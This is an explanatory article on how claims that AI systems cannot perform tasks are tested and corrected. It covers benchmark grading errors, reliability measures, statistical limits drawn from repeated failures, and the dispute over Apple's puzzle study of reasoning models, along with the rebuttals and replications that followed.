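# How errors in published claims that AI cannot do something are found and corrected

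## What it takes to show that an AI system cannot do something

Researchers test AI systems on puzzles, exams and samples of real work, and some of the most widely cited studies report that a system could not plan, reason or do a job that people are paid to do. A negative capability result is a published finding that an AI system fails at a task, offered as evidence that it lacks an ability. These findings also matter outside research, since developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. Later work has traced some of the reported failures to the tests themselves.

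CORE-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Each task asks an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use tools) to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and answer questions about the results. In late November 2025, the Princeton team that runs the leaderboard reported that Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, got 42% of the tasks right. Within days, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model in a different scaffold, the program that supplies a model with its tools and instructions, and it scored 78%. The team then read through the remaining failures by hand. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the automatic grader had marked valid answers wrong on eight tasks, and that a ninth was impossible because a dataset it needed had disappeared from the web. These corrections raised the score to 95%, with no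 change to the model itself since the first test.

The faulty grading and the vanished dataset are artifacts, which are features of the test, not the system, that produce or enlarge a measured failure. The jump from 42% to 78% came from better elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time to get a system's best performance. Elicitation that works well for one model can work poorly for another. On the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scores 51% with the original scaffold and 42% with Carlini's.

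Performance is what a system did in a given test, and capability is what it can do under suitable conditions. Linguists and psychologists have long made the same distinction between performance and competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI and warns that neither passing nor failing a single test establishes whether a system has an ability.

### Failure, unreliability and inability

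A headline that AI "can't" do something may rest on any of three claims. A claim of failure is that a system got particular items wrong with a particular prompt and settings. A claim of unreliability is that it gets such items right on some attempts and wrong on others. A claim of inability, the strongest of the three, is that it would not succeed under any suitable conditions.

Most studies establish a failure, but many abstracts claim something broader. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited the abstracts of papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of them state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the particular models tested. In their hypothetical example, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without step-by-step reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis,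 a newspaper shortens this to "AI", and a doctor who sees the headline cannot tell which product failed. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so their figure measures how often the wording goes beyond the evidence, not how many of the conclusions are false.

One genuine success refutes a claim of inability. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI (a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers) solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. That refuted the claim that such models cannot do original mathematics, however many other problems the same model had missed. But a correct answer is not always a genuine success. Blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average, and the answer may have been in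 the model's training data.

Papers also differ somewhat on how often a system must succeed to count as able. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that standard, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts lacks the capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) uses a much looser standard, treating a question as within a model's range once the chance of success on one attempt passes a threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The stricter standard suits a buyer who wants the work done, while the looser one suits anyone relying on a claim of inability for safety, because a person with bad intentions can often try again and discard the failures.

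An average score hides unreliability, so reliability has to be measured separately. Suppose two models each attempt ten tasks four times, and each succeeds on 60% of attempts. The first solves six of the tasks every time and the other four never. The second solves nine of the tasks at least once but none of them all four times. The second model can do more of the tasks, but a user could not safely leave any of them to it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar example to separate lost capability from lost reliability.

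In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency regardless of success. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks with this and other measures, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

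Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to easy questions. The team wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From the results, the team estimated the probability that a model gets at least one of sixteen attempts at a family right (four per question), and the probability that it gets all sixteen right. Every model scored 98.5% or higher on the first measure. On the second, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 18.6%.

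Small error rates matter much more when a system must be right on every attempt. A system that is right 99% of the time on independent attempts gets sixteen in a row right only 85% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the every-time measure. Producing a correct answer from the model does not rebut a finding like this, because the finding is consistent with the model giving many correct answers.

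Artifacts explain little of the shortfall. Of the 5,823 failed attempts, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals, and 2% were answers that hit the length limit. If all the refusals, length-limit failures and the handful of software errors had been counted as correct, no model's every-time score would have risen by more than five points. A second AI model reviewed the wrong answers and flagged about 3% of them as possibly defensible.

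However, the scores do not describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel had got it wrong at least once, although 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the question-writing had ended. People also make mistakes on these questions. Human testers, working without calculators or other aids, answered 90.8% of the lead questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy would get sixteen in a row right about one time in five, but nobody took the test in that form. Scores also depend on the settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% to 67.6% on the every-time measure when it was allowed to reason at greater length. A claim that a model is unreliable therefore needs to state its conditions, as does a claim that a model fails.

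On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six runs. Missing a question all six times suggests that the model cannot answer that question.

### What a run of failures rules out

An AI system's failure at a task is weaker evidence that it cannot do the task than it looks. In July 2020, soon after OpenAI gave outside users access to GPT-3, then the largest language model, the writer Gwern posted a reminder to people testing it: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having a model generate an answer, usually with some randomness in word choice. Gwern (2020) added that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, some other prompt or setting eventually worked.

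Gwern's essay *GPT 3* compares testing an AI system to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the psychologist. The child can hardly get a high score by accident, but can get a low one for many reasons unrelated to intelligence. The essay also describes how Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of language models, searched for questions that GPT-3 would fail. They used the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of it. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

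The other half stayed unsolved, which is a reason not to take the remark too literally. Read strictly, it would mean that no evidence could ever support a claim of inability, because there is always another prompt to try. Gwern was less strict in practice. One experiment tested parity, which means whether a string of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Gwern looked at the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the two possible answers, and they stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples the prompt contained. This is better evidence of a missing ability than a list of wrong answers, since a model with a partial grasp of the task should lean at least slightly towards the right answer.

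When researchers' only evidence is a run of wrong answers, they can calculate how high the model's true success rate could still be. Suppose that a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 25 attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)²⁵, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 0.113. A researcher who sees no successes in 25 tries can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is no higher than about 11%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this approximation to set a limit of about 2.3% after 128 straight failures, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300. For the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* that a model missed six times out of six, the exact formula allows a true success rate of up to 39%.

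Success rates well below these limits can matter when a user is free to retry. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. A model with a 2% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing 25 times in a row, and a researcher who saw this might well report that it cannot do the task. Given 100 attempts, the same model has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

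The limit also applies only to the prompt and settings that produced the failures. If a correct answer takes 3,000 words and the test cuts the model off at 2,000, the success rate under that setting is zero. Repeating the test a million times would reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but it wouldn't show what the model could do if it were allowed to write more.

### Artifacts and the checks that expose them

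*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound test. A system should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question, and the grading should mark an attempt as successful if and only if it completed the task. Most artifacts behind false reports of failure fall into six types, each of which breaks one of these conditions.

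- Output limit: a correct answer needs more tokens (the units of text, often pieces of words, that a language model reads and writes) than the model may produce in one answer. The check is to work out the length of a correct answer in advance and see whether the failed answers stop at the limit. Critics made this objection to the puzzle experiments in which Apple researchers reported what Quanta Magazine quotes as a "complete accuracy collapse".
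- Unsolvable instance: the item has no correct solution under its stated rules. A reference solver, meaning a program written to solve every item, exposes these, and Zhu and colleagues also advise looking closely at any easy task that agents keep failing.
- Prompt or answer format: the model misreads the instruction, or gives the right answer in a form that the test does not accept. Rewording the prompt and accepting equivalent answers will show how much of the failure depends on the form.
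- Grader or answer key: the program, model or person marking the answers makes mistakes, or the stored answers are wrong. The check is for someone who knows the subject to read the responses marked wrong and solve the items afresh; *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from one well-known exam.
- Auxiliary demand: the test requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure, as when a child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs fails a test of this because the question is worded confusingly. The check is to remove the extra demand while leaving the rest of the task alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the case of a model that cannot answer in the required format but still assigns a higher probability to the right completion.
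- Missing tools: the task depends on a calculator, a code interpreter or a working website that the test withholds or breaks. Rerunning the test with the tools in place exposes this, and so does a log of tool errors, since in one web-browsing benchmark limits on the number of page requests had been stopping agents from finishing their tasks.

Some flaws in a test become visible only when AI systems improve. When the CORE-Bench team built their benchmark, the best agent scored around 20%, and little exposed the grading errors. Stronger agents later solved tasks by valid methods the team had not foreseen, and the grader marked them wrong. Finding no errors in a test's early years is therefore only weak evidence that agents' remaining failures on it are real.

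Artifacts can raise scores as well as lower them. A model that trains on leaked test items can repeat the answers without having the ability being tested. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to the models within a year. Lenient grading can also raise scores. In a benchmark of airline customer service, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible by design and the benchmark counted an empty reply as a correct refusal.

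Finding an artifact in a study that reports a failure does not show that the AI system has the ability, and scores that suggest success can also be faulty. Researchers have to repair the test and run it again, which can raise or lower the score. Better grading raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench by 17 points. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, repairs by Zhu and colleagues removed an overestimate of 33 points.

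## Apple's puzzle experiments and the dispute over them

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI fell to near-zero accuracy on every kind of simple puzzle they tested once the puzzles grew past a certain size. According to a rebuttal that appeared within days and was written mostly by an AI model, the models failed because of the output limit and because some puzzles had no solution. The rebuttal's human author soon withdrew the calculation behind the output-limit claim. The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, but it applies to only some of the results.

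### Four puzzles at growing sizes

Researchers usually test reasoning models on mathematics problems, some of which may have been in the models' training data. Shojaee and colleagues found a hint of this in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, yet the models scored lower on it. One possible reason is that the models had seen the 2024 questions in training. With a puzzle, a researcher can raise the difficulty without changing the rules, and a program can check every move. The team used four:

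- Tower of Hanoi: a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, has to move from one peg to another by way of a third. Only one disk moves at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones trade places across a single empty space. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump forward over one checker of the other color.
- River Crossing: several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, which cannot cross empty. No actor may be in the presence of someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
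- Blocks World: stacks of lettered blocks have to end up in a new arrangement, and only the top block of a stack can move.

Larger puzzles have longer solutions. To move *N* disks in Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the *N* − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Checker Jumping with *N* checkers of each color takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves, and solutions to the other two puzzles grow roughly in proportion to the puzzle's size.

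Most of the experiments compared a model that reasons before answering with a matched model that doesn't. The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying model. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

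An answer had to list every move. Before scoring, Shojaee and colleagues filtered the answers to make sure they followed the requested format. A simulator then played the moves in order. For an attempt to pass, every move had to be legal and the last one had to reach the goal, but the solution could be longer than necessary.

### The collapse

The results depended on puzzle size. On small puzzles, models without reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to near zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. Because reasoning uses up tokens, part of this comparison gave both models in a pair the same total number of tokens and checked whether any of their attempts succeeded. Even with the extra attempts, both kinds of model still collapsed on the large puzzles.

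On Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Gary Marcus, a critic who had earlier looked for questions that GPT-3 would fail, wrote in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that Claude got less than 80% of attempts right with seven disks and almost none with eight. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles got larger, but near the point of collapse they began to use fewer, even though they were mostly well below the output limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. The Apple team also checked the partial solutions inside the reasoning text. On easy puzzles, a model often reached the right answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it reached the right answer late, after many wrong ones. On puzzles beyond the collapse, it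 never reached the right answer and often stuck with an early mistake.

Solution length did not predict which puzzles a model would fail. Claude was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Its first error in River Crossing came as early as the fourth move. The Apple team suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so the models' training data would have included few of them.

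The team also put a solution procedure into the prompt for two of the puzzles, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The team found this surprising, since following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one.

The result for Tower of Hanoi is less surprising than it seems, because the prompt gave Claude little new information. In a transcript that the team printed, Claude wrote out the standard procedure unprompted while solving a two-disk puzzle. The models had the procedure and still failed, which suggests that the trouble was in carrying it out. The result for Checker Jumping is harder to interpret because the supplied procedure was a trial-and-error search, which tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends. A model that followed it would still have had to search for the solution, which is the work that the prompt was supposed to remove.

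Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the falling use of reasoning tokens suggests a "fundamental" limit on how far these models' reasoning can scale. This is a claim about what the models cannot do, but 25 straight failures at one puzzle size show only that the model's success rate at that size, with that prompt and those settings, is probably below about 11%.

### The output limit and the arithmetic

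On June 10, 2025, Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment on the Apple study. Lawsen (2025) argued that the study had mistaken limits on output for failures of reasoning. The number of moves in Tower of Hanoi doubles with each disk, so with enough disks a correct answer exceeds the output limit of 64,000 tokens, and no model could pass, however well it understood the puzzle.

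The table helps locate that point by giving the length of a correct answer if the model writes the list of moves once, and if it rewrites the whole list so far after every move. Writing one move in the requested format takes about 10 tokens, a figure Lawsen checked with OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, list written once | Tokens, list rewritten after every move |
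|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 336 million |

If the model writes the list of moves once, the answer for eight disks takes up 4% of the output limit, and the longest answer that fits is the one for twelve disks. The limit therefore cannot explain a collapse near eight disks, but it does mean that results from thirteen disks upward provide no evidence about reasoning.

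The first version of the rebuttal reached the opposite answer because it used the second assumption. If a solution has *M* moves and the model rewrites the list of moves so far after each one, it writes 1 + 2 + ... + *M* moves in all, which is *M*(*M* + 1)/2. At 10 tokens per move, that comes to about 5 × (2^*N*)² tokens for *N* disks. The total passes 64,000 between six and seven disks, close to where the models had begun to fail, which made the explanation look convincing. For eight disks, though, the assumption overstates the length of the answer by a factor of 128.

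The assumption of quadratic growth came from a line in Apple's prompt instructing the models to include the "complete list of moves" whenever they explored a possible solution in their reasoning. Read strictly, this might mean repeating the list at every step. Several readers pointed out that the models did not do this. On long puzzles, they went straight to the final list. The second version of the rebuttal, dated June 16, incorporated this correction, replacing quadratic growth with linear growth and putting the limit at 12 to 13 disks. It also fixed a smaller error in the first version, which stated 5 tokens per move but used 10 in its formulas.

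Lawsen reports that the AI model's draft of the rebuttal assumed linear growth, and that a human who read the draft before publication suggested the quadratic version. Many people had blamed the rebuttal's mistakes on the model, which helped to write it.

Even with the corrected arithmetic, a twelve-disk solution may not have fit within the 64,000-token limit, which covered the reasoning as well as the answer. A model that drafted the full list once in its reasoning, as the prompt asked, and then repeated it in the answer would need about 82,000 tokens. With eleven disks it would need about 41,000, well under the limit.

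### Whether the models stopped early

The corrected calculation no longer explained the collapse at eight disks, so the second version of the rebuttal offered a new explanation. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models chose to stop because they expected the answer to be too long. On this account, they understood the puzzle but misjudged how much room they had. Both versions concluded that the failures reflected constraints on length, not on reasoning.

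This claim differs from the original one, and there is little evidence for it. The main evidence is a post on X in which a model solving Tower of Hanoi wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long." Sukhareva objected in *On Illusion of Thinking* that a screenshot of one answer is an anecdote. The person who posted it was asking about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and had not called the Apple study flawed. More randomness makes a wrong move more likely in a long list.

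Apple's data fit poorly with both ideas. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 50 of 255, and an answer that breaks the rules there is wrong whether or not the model finishes the list. The format filter should also have removed some of the answers that trailed off into a description of the pattern, though a shortened list in the right format could have passed and been counted as a failure. When the team reran DeepSeek-R1 with the temperature set to remove randomness, it collapsed on Tower of Hanoi at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness had helped it slightly. Some attempts may still have failed because the model cut its answer short, or because of the small slips that any model makes over hundreds of moves.

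Lawsen also asked models for a short program, in the language Lua, that would print the solution for 15 disks. The full list would have run to 32,767 moves and about 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. The rebuttal reports "very high" accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, each using under 5,000 tokens. It gives no accuracy figures, and notes in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough trials for a proper statistical sample. It also calls these "the same models," though only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in Apple's experiments.

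Even with more trials, the test would measure a different ability from the one Apple studied. Writing a program for Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students, and the same few lines work for any number of disks, so solving 15 disks this way is no harder than solving three. A correct program shows that the model knows the procedure, but not that it can carry out the procedure itself, one move after another, which is what Apple tested. The program is still the better answer for a user who just needs the puzzle solved.

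The rebuttal's other complaints are about how the study measured difficulty. Apple ranked puzzles by the number of moves they require, but each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while Blocks World offers many choices at each step. Apple's results support this complaint, since Claude solved one puzzle that requires 31 moves but failed another that requires 11. Apple's team also cautioned against comparing different puzzles by number of moves.

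Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest possible solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding a reasonably short solution takes time proportional to the number of blocks, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. A model that followed the instruction could have used its tokens on a harder problem than the one the simulator checked. A later version of the paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum." Nobody has reported how much the wording changed the scores.

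### A joke that many people took seriously

The Apple study spread quickly, and people often overstated its claims. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* quotes a post, of a type that circulated widely, declaring that Apple had "just proved" that models such as Claude and DeepSeek-R1 "don't actually reason at all." *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* also ran pieces that drew on the study.

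The rebuttal also spread quickly, partly because its first version listed "C. Opus, Anthropic" as lead author, meaning Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models. In *Anthropic fires back*, RCR Wireless at first mistook the paper for the company's own reply to Apple, then corrected the article. Lawsen later removed Claude's name because the preprint server does not allow AI systems as authors, and added a note on who had done what. Claude did most of the writing, while Lawsen supplied the main idea, ran the experiments and spotted the mistake in River Crossing.

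Lawsen had meant the paper at least partly as a joke. In a later essay, quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen recalls a researcher in the field explaining that reviewers regularly receive conference submissions of about this quality. Lawsen's "obvious satire" apparently looked no different from work that many people present as serious research. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," Lawsen writes. Kellogg also pointed out that Lawsen had identified real problems with the Apple paper, including a puzzle that was impossible to solve.

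Marcus took the joke as grounds for dismissing the whole rebuttal. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he called it "an error-ridden joke" and wrote that Apple's finding "still looks to be basically correct." He had already answered seven common criticisms of the study in an earlier essay, where he argued that the rebuttal's account of complexity did not fit the data. He was right about the output limit. But the objection about unsolvable puzzles did not depend on the rebuttal's faulty arithmetic or its tone, and Marcus doesn't discuss that objection in his updates.

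Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks struggle with distribution shift, meaning problems unlike the ones they trained on, and he attributed the failures in the Apple study to it. As further evidence, he cited a new programming benchmark on which models scored zero on the hardest problems. Distribution shift may explain some failures, but Apple's experiments can't confirm that. Adding disks makes Tower of Hanoi less familiar and also makes the answer longer, and either could lower accuracy. Marcus closed by endorsing a software engineer's remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems." That is no longer true in general, since an OpenAI model solved an open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

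Part of the disagreement was about why the Apple result mattered, which the study's data could not settle. In the first essay, Marcus wrote that he had no interest in an artificial general intelligence that can't do arithmetic, and noted that an ordinary computer solves Tower of Hanoi with ease. The programmer Simon Willison thought the study had received far more attention than it deserved. He wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that reasoning models were already useful, particularly with tools, whether or not they could reliably solve these puzzles. Marcus replied that even if the models were somewhat useful, people could still criticize claims that general intelligence was close.

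### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Whether a River Crossing puzzle has a solution depends on the number of pairs, *N*, and the number of people the boat can hold, *k*. For boats that hold at least two, a solution exists if *k* is 4 or more, or if *N* is no larger than 2*k* − 1. A boat for two can therefore take up to three pairs across, and a boat for three up to five. Apple used a boat for two with two or three pairs and a boat for three with four or more, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible.

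The grader marked every answer to these puzzles wrong and would have rejected even a reply that no solution existed. Lawsen made the stronger claim that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems," but the rebuttal gives no example of a model doing this. A reference solver would have exposed the mistake by failing to find a solution for six pairs.

However, accuracy in River Crossing had already fallen to near zero at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles did not cause the collapse. They added a long run of zeros to the graph after that point, which made the failure look more extensive than the evidence supported.

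The smallest puzzle, with two pairs, was also flawed, in the models' favor. Apple's prompt included a sample answer to show the format, and the sample correctly solved that puzzle, so solving it would show little about a model's ability. Even so, in one transcript the team printed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an invalid crossing for two pairs and declared it correct.

### The replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro

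Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the two disputed puzzles to test whether models would still fail once the output was short and the puzzles were solvable. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they used a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran ten trials for each setting.

For Tower of Hanoi, they broke the task into stages. Each prompt gave the current position of the disks and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the resulting position. Every answer was well below the output limit, and Gemini had no reason to cut a list short. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. The number of tokens it used per request rose with difficulty and then dropped once the puzzle was too hard, much as Apple had reported.

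This is the best evidence against the output limit as the main explanation, but it has weaknesses. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. The comparison with a single long answer also relies on Apple's results for Claude and DeepSeek, which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues estimated by eye from the published graphs. And splitting up the task shortens each answer without reducing the total number of moves that must be right. In their abstract, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues are suitably cautious and attribute the failures only partly to limits in the model's reasoning.

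The group also tried having two copies of the model take turns proposing the next few moves, but this did worse. The pair began to struggle at four disks, and in most trials they kept making legal moves back and forth without finishing. They used plenty of tokens, which shows that using more tokens does not by itself solve the puzzle. Anyone who had run only this version might have reported that Gemini collapses at four disks, even though the same model did better with a simpler set-up.

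The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, with up to 100 pairs and boats for two, three and four people. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. They conclude in the abstract that once tests include only solvable problems, reasoning models "effortlessly solve large instances."

That summary is too generous, because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Nobody is apart from their own agent, so the rule about agents never restricts a move. Each round trip moves one more pair across, so *N* pairs need 2*N* − 3 crossings, which is 197 for 100 pairs. Producing 197 correct moves is a real achievement for a model that supposedly cannot follow a procedure, but the model has very little left to plan once it has found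 the pattern.

With a boat for three, two pairs cannot cross together, so the solver has to split pairs up and keep track of who is left with whom. Gemini did worst here, at four and especially at five pairs, and used the most tokens. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report this clearly in their results and explain it by the small number of valid solutions at that size. But in their discussion, they describe puzzles with a boat for three and more than five pairs as having more solutions and being easier to solve. By their own solvability condition, those puzzles have no solutions.

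Gemini did worst on small puzzles that needed careful planning and did well on a very large one that needed almost none. The River Crossing results therefore give little support to the idea that models fail once a puzzle passes a certain size. The replication is still consistent with the narrower claim that models struggle when a puzzle has few solutions and a single wrong choice rules them out.

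### Apple's revision

In November 2025, the Apple team released a revised text. They removed the Tower of Hanoi results above 12 disks, where the answer no longer fits within the output limit, and the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. They presented the River Crossing change as leaving the main finding intact, because the collapse had already begun at three pairs.

Both removals were right, and they address the two main objections. The revision keeps the most important Tower of Hanoi results, because the collapse near eight disks falls well inside the new range. It also keeps the 12-disk puzzle, where a model that drafts its answer before giving it would run out of tokens.

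The claim about three pairs holds for the models Apple tested, but not for all reasoning models. A two-person boat can get at most three pairs across the river, so the solvable puzzles with that boat are the same small ones Apple used. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues list them among the easiest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both findings can be true because the two groups tested different models. But a task that is easy for one reasoning model cannot be a fundamental limit of reasoning models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor found the same overreach, from the tested models to models in general, in many abstracts.

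The version of the paper published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, added results for another matched pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. It also softened the end of the abstract, dropping "crucial" and "true" from the phrase "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities," which remains in the version on Apple's website. Shojaee and colleagues kept their central claims that the models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize and suffer a complete collapse in accuracy.

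| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi collapses near eight disks | Shojaee and colleagues | Stands for the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at about the same size, even when it worked in short stages. |
| Models reason less as puzzles become too hard | Shojaee and colleagues | Stands as an observation, and the replication found a similar pattern. The cause is unknown. |
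| Supplying the procedure does not help | Shojaee and colleagues | Stands for Tower of Hanoi. The procedure for Checker Jumping still required a search. |
| River Crossing collapses from three pairs | Shojaee and colleagues | Stands for Apple's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro found these puzzles easy. |
| The collapse reveals a fundamental limit on reasoning | Shojaee and colleagues | Unproven. The results cover particular models, prompts and settings. |
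| The output limit caused the collapse | Lawsen, first version | Wrong near eight disks, and Lawsen withdrew the calculation. Correct from 13 disks, and possibly from 12. |
| Models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long | Lawsen, second version | Weak. It rests mainly on one screenshot, and the first wrong moves came early in the list. |
| Models succeed when they can write a program | Lawsen | Likely, though the test had few trials. It shows that models know the procedure, not that they can carry it out move by move. |
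| Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution | Lawsen | Correct from six pairs. Apple removed them. |
| Models easily solve large River Crossing puzzles that have solutions | Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | True with a boat for four. Gemini was weakest at four and five pairs with a boat for three. |
| The failures come from unfamiliar problems | Marcus | Untested. Larger puzzles are less familiar but also have longer answers. |

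## Experiments that separate planning from carrying out long procedures

A model can fail a long puzzle because it does not know how to solve it, or because it knows the procedure but makes a mistake in carrying it out, which is called an execution error. Apple's accuracy scores do not distinguish between these causes, since one wrong move was enough to fail an answer. To find out how much of the collapse execution errors explain, researchers have given models the plan in advance, corrected their mistakes, or let them use a computer to carry out the steps.

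### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes *T* steps correctly with probability *p*^*T*. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument and gave theoretical evidence that errors build up exponentially as tasks get longer.

Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed all the working. They concluded that the models were mostly matching patterns from their training data instead of applying the rules, and that early mistakes then spoiled later steps. Unlike a model that only matches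 patterns, a model that makes a mistake partway through may still have learned the procedure.

Slips alone can produce what looks like a collapse in accuracy. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks needs 255 moves. A model that solves it half the time has a per-move accuracy *p* of 0.5^(1/255), or about 0.9973, which means roughly one slip every 370 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
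| 6 | 63 | 84% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0.4% |

The error rate per move is the same in every row. Success still falls from 71% with seven disks to 6% with ten, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. On a graph with the number of disks along the bottom, the drop looks like a threshold.

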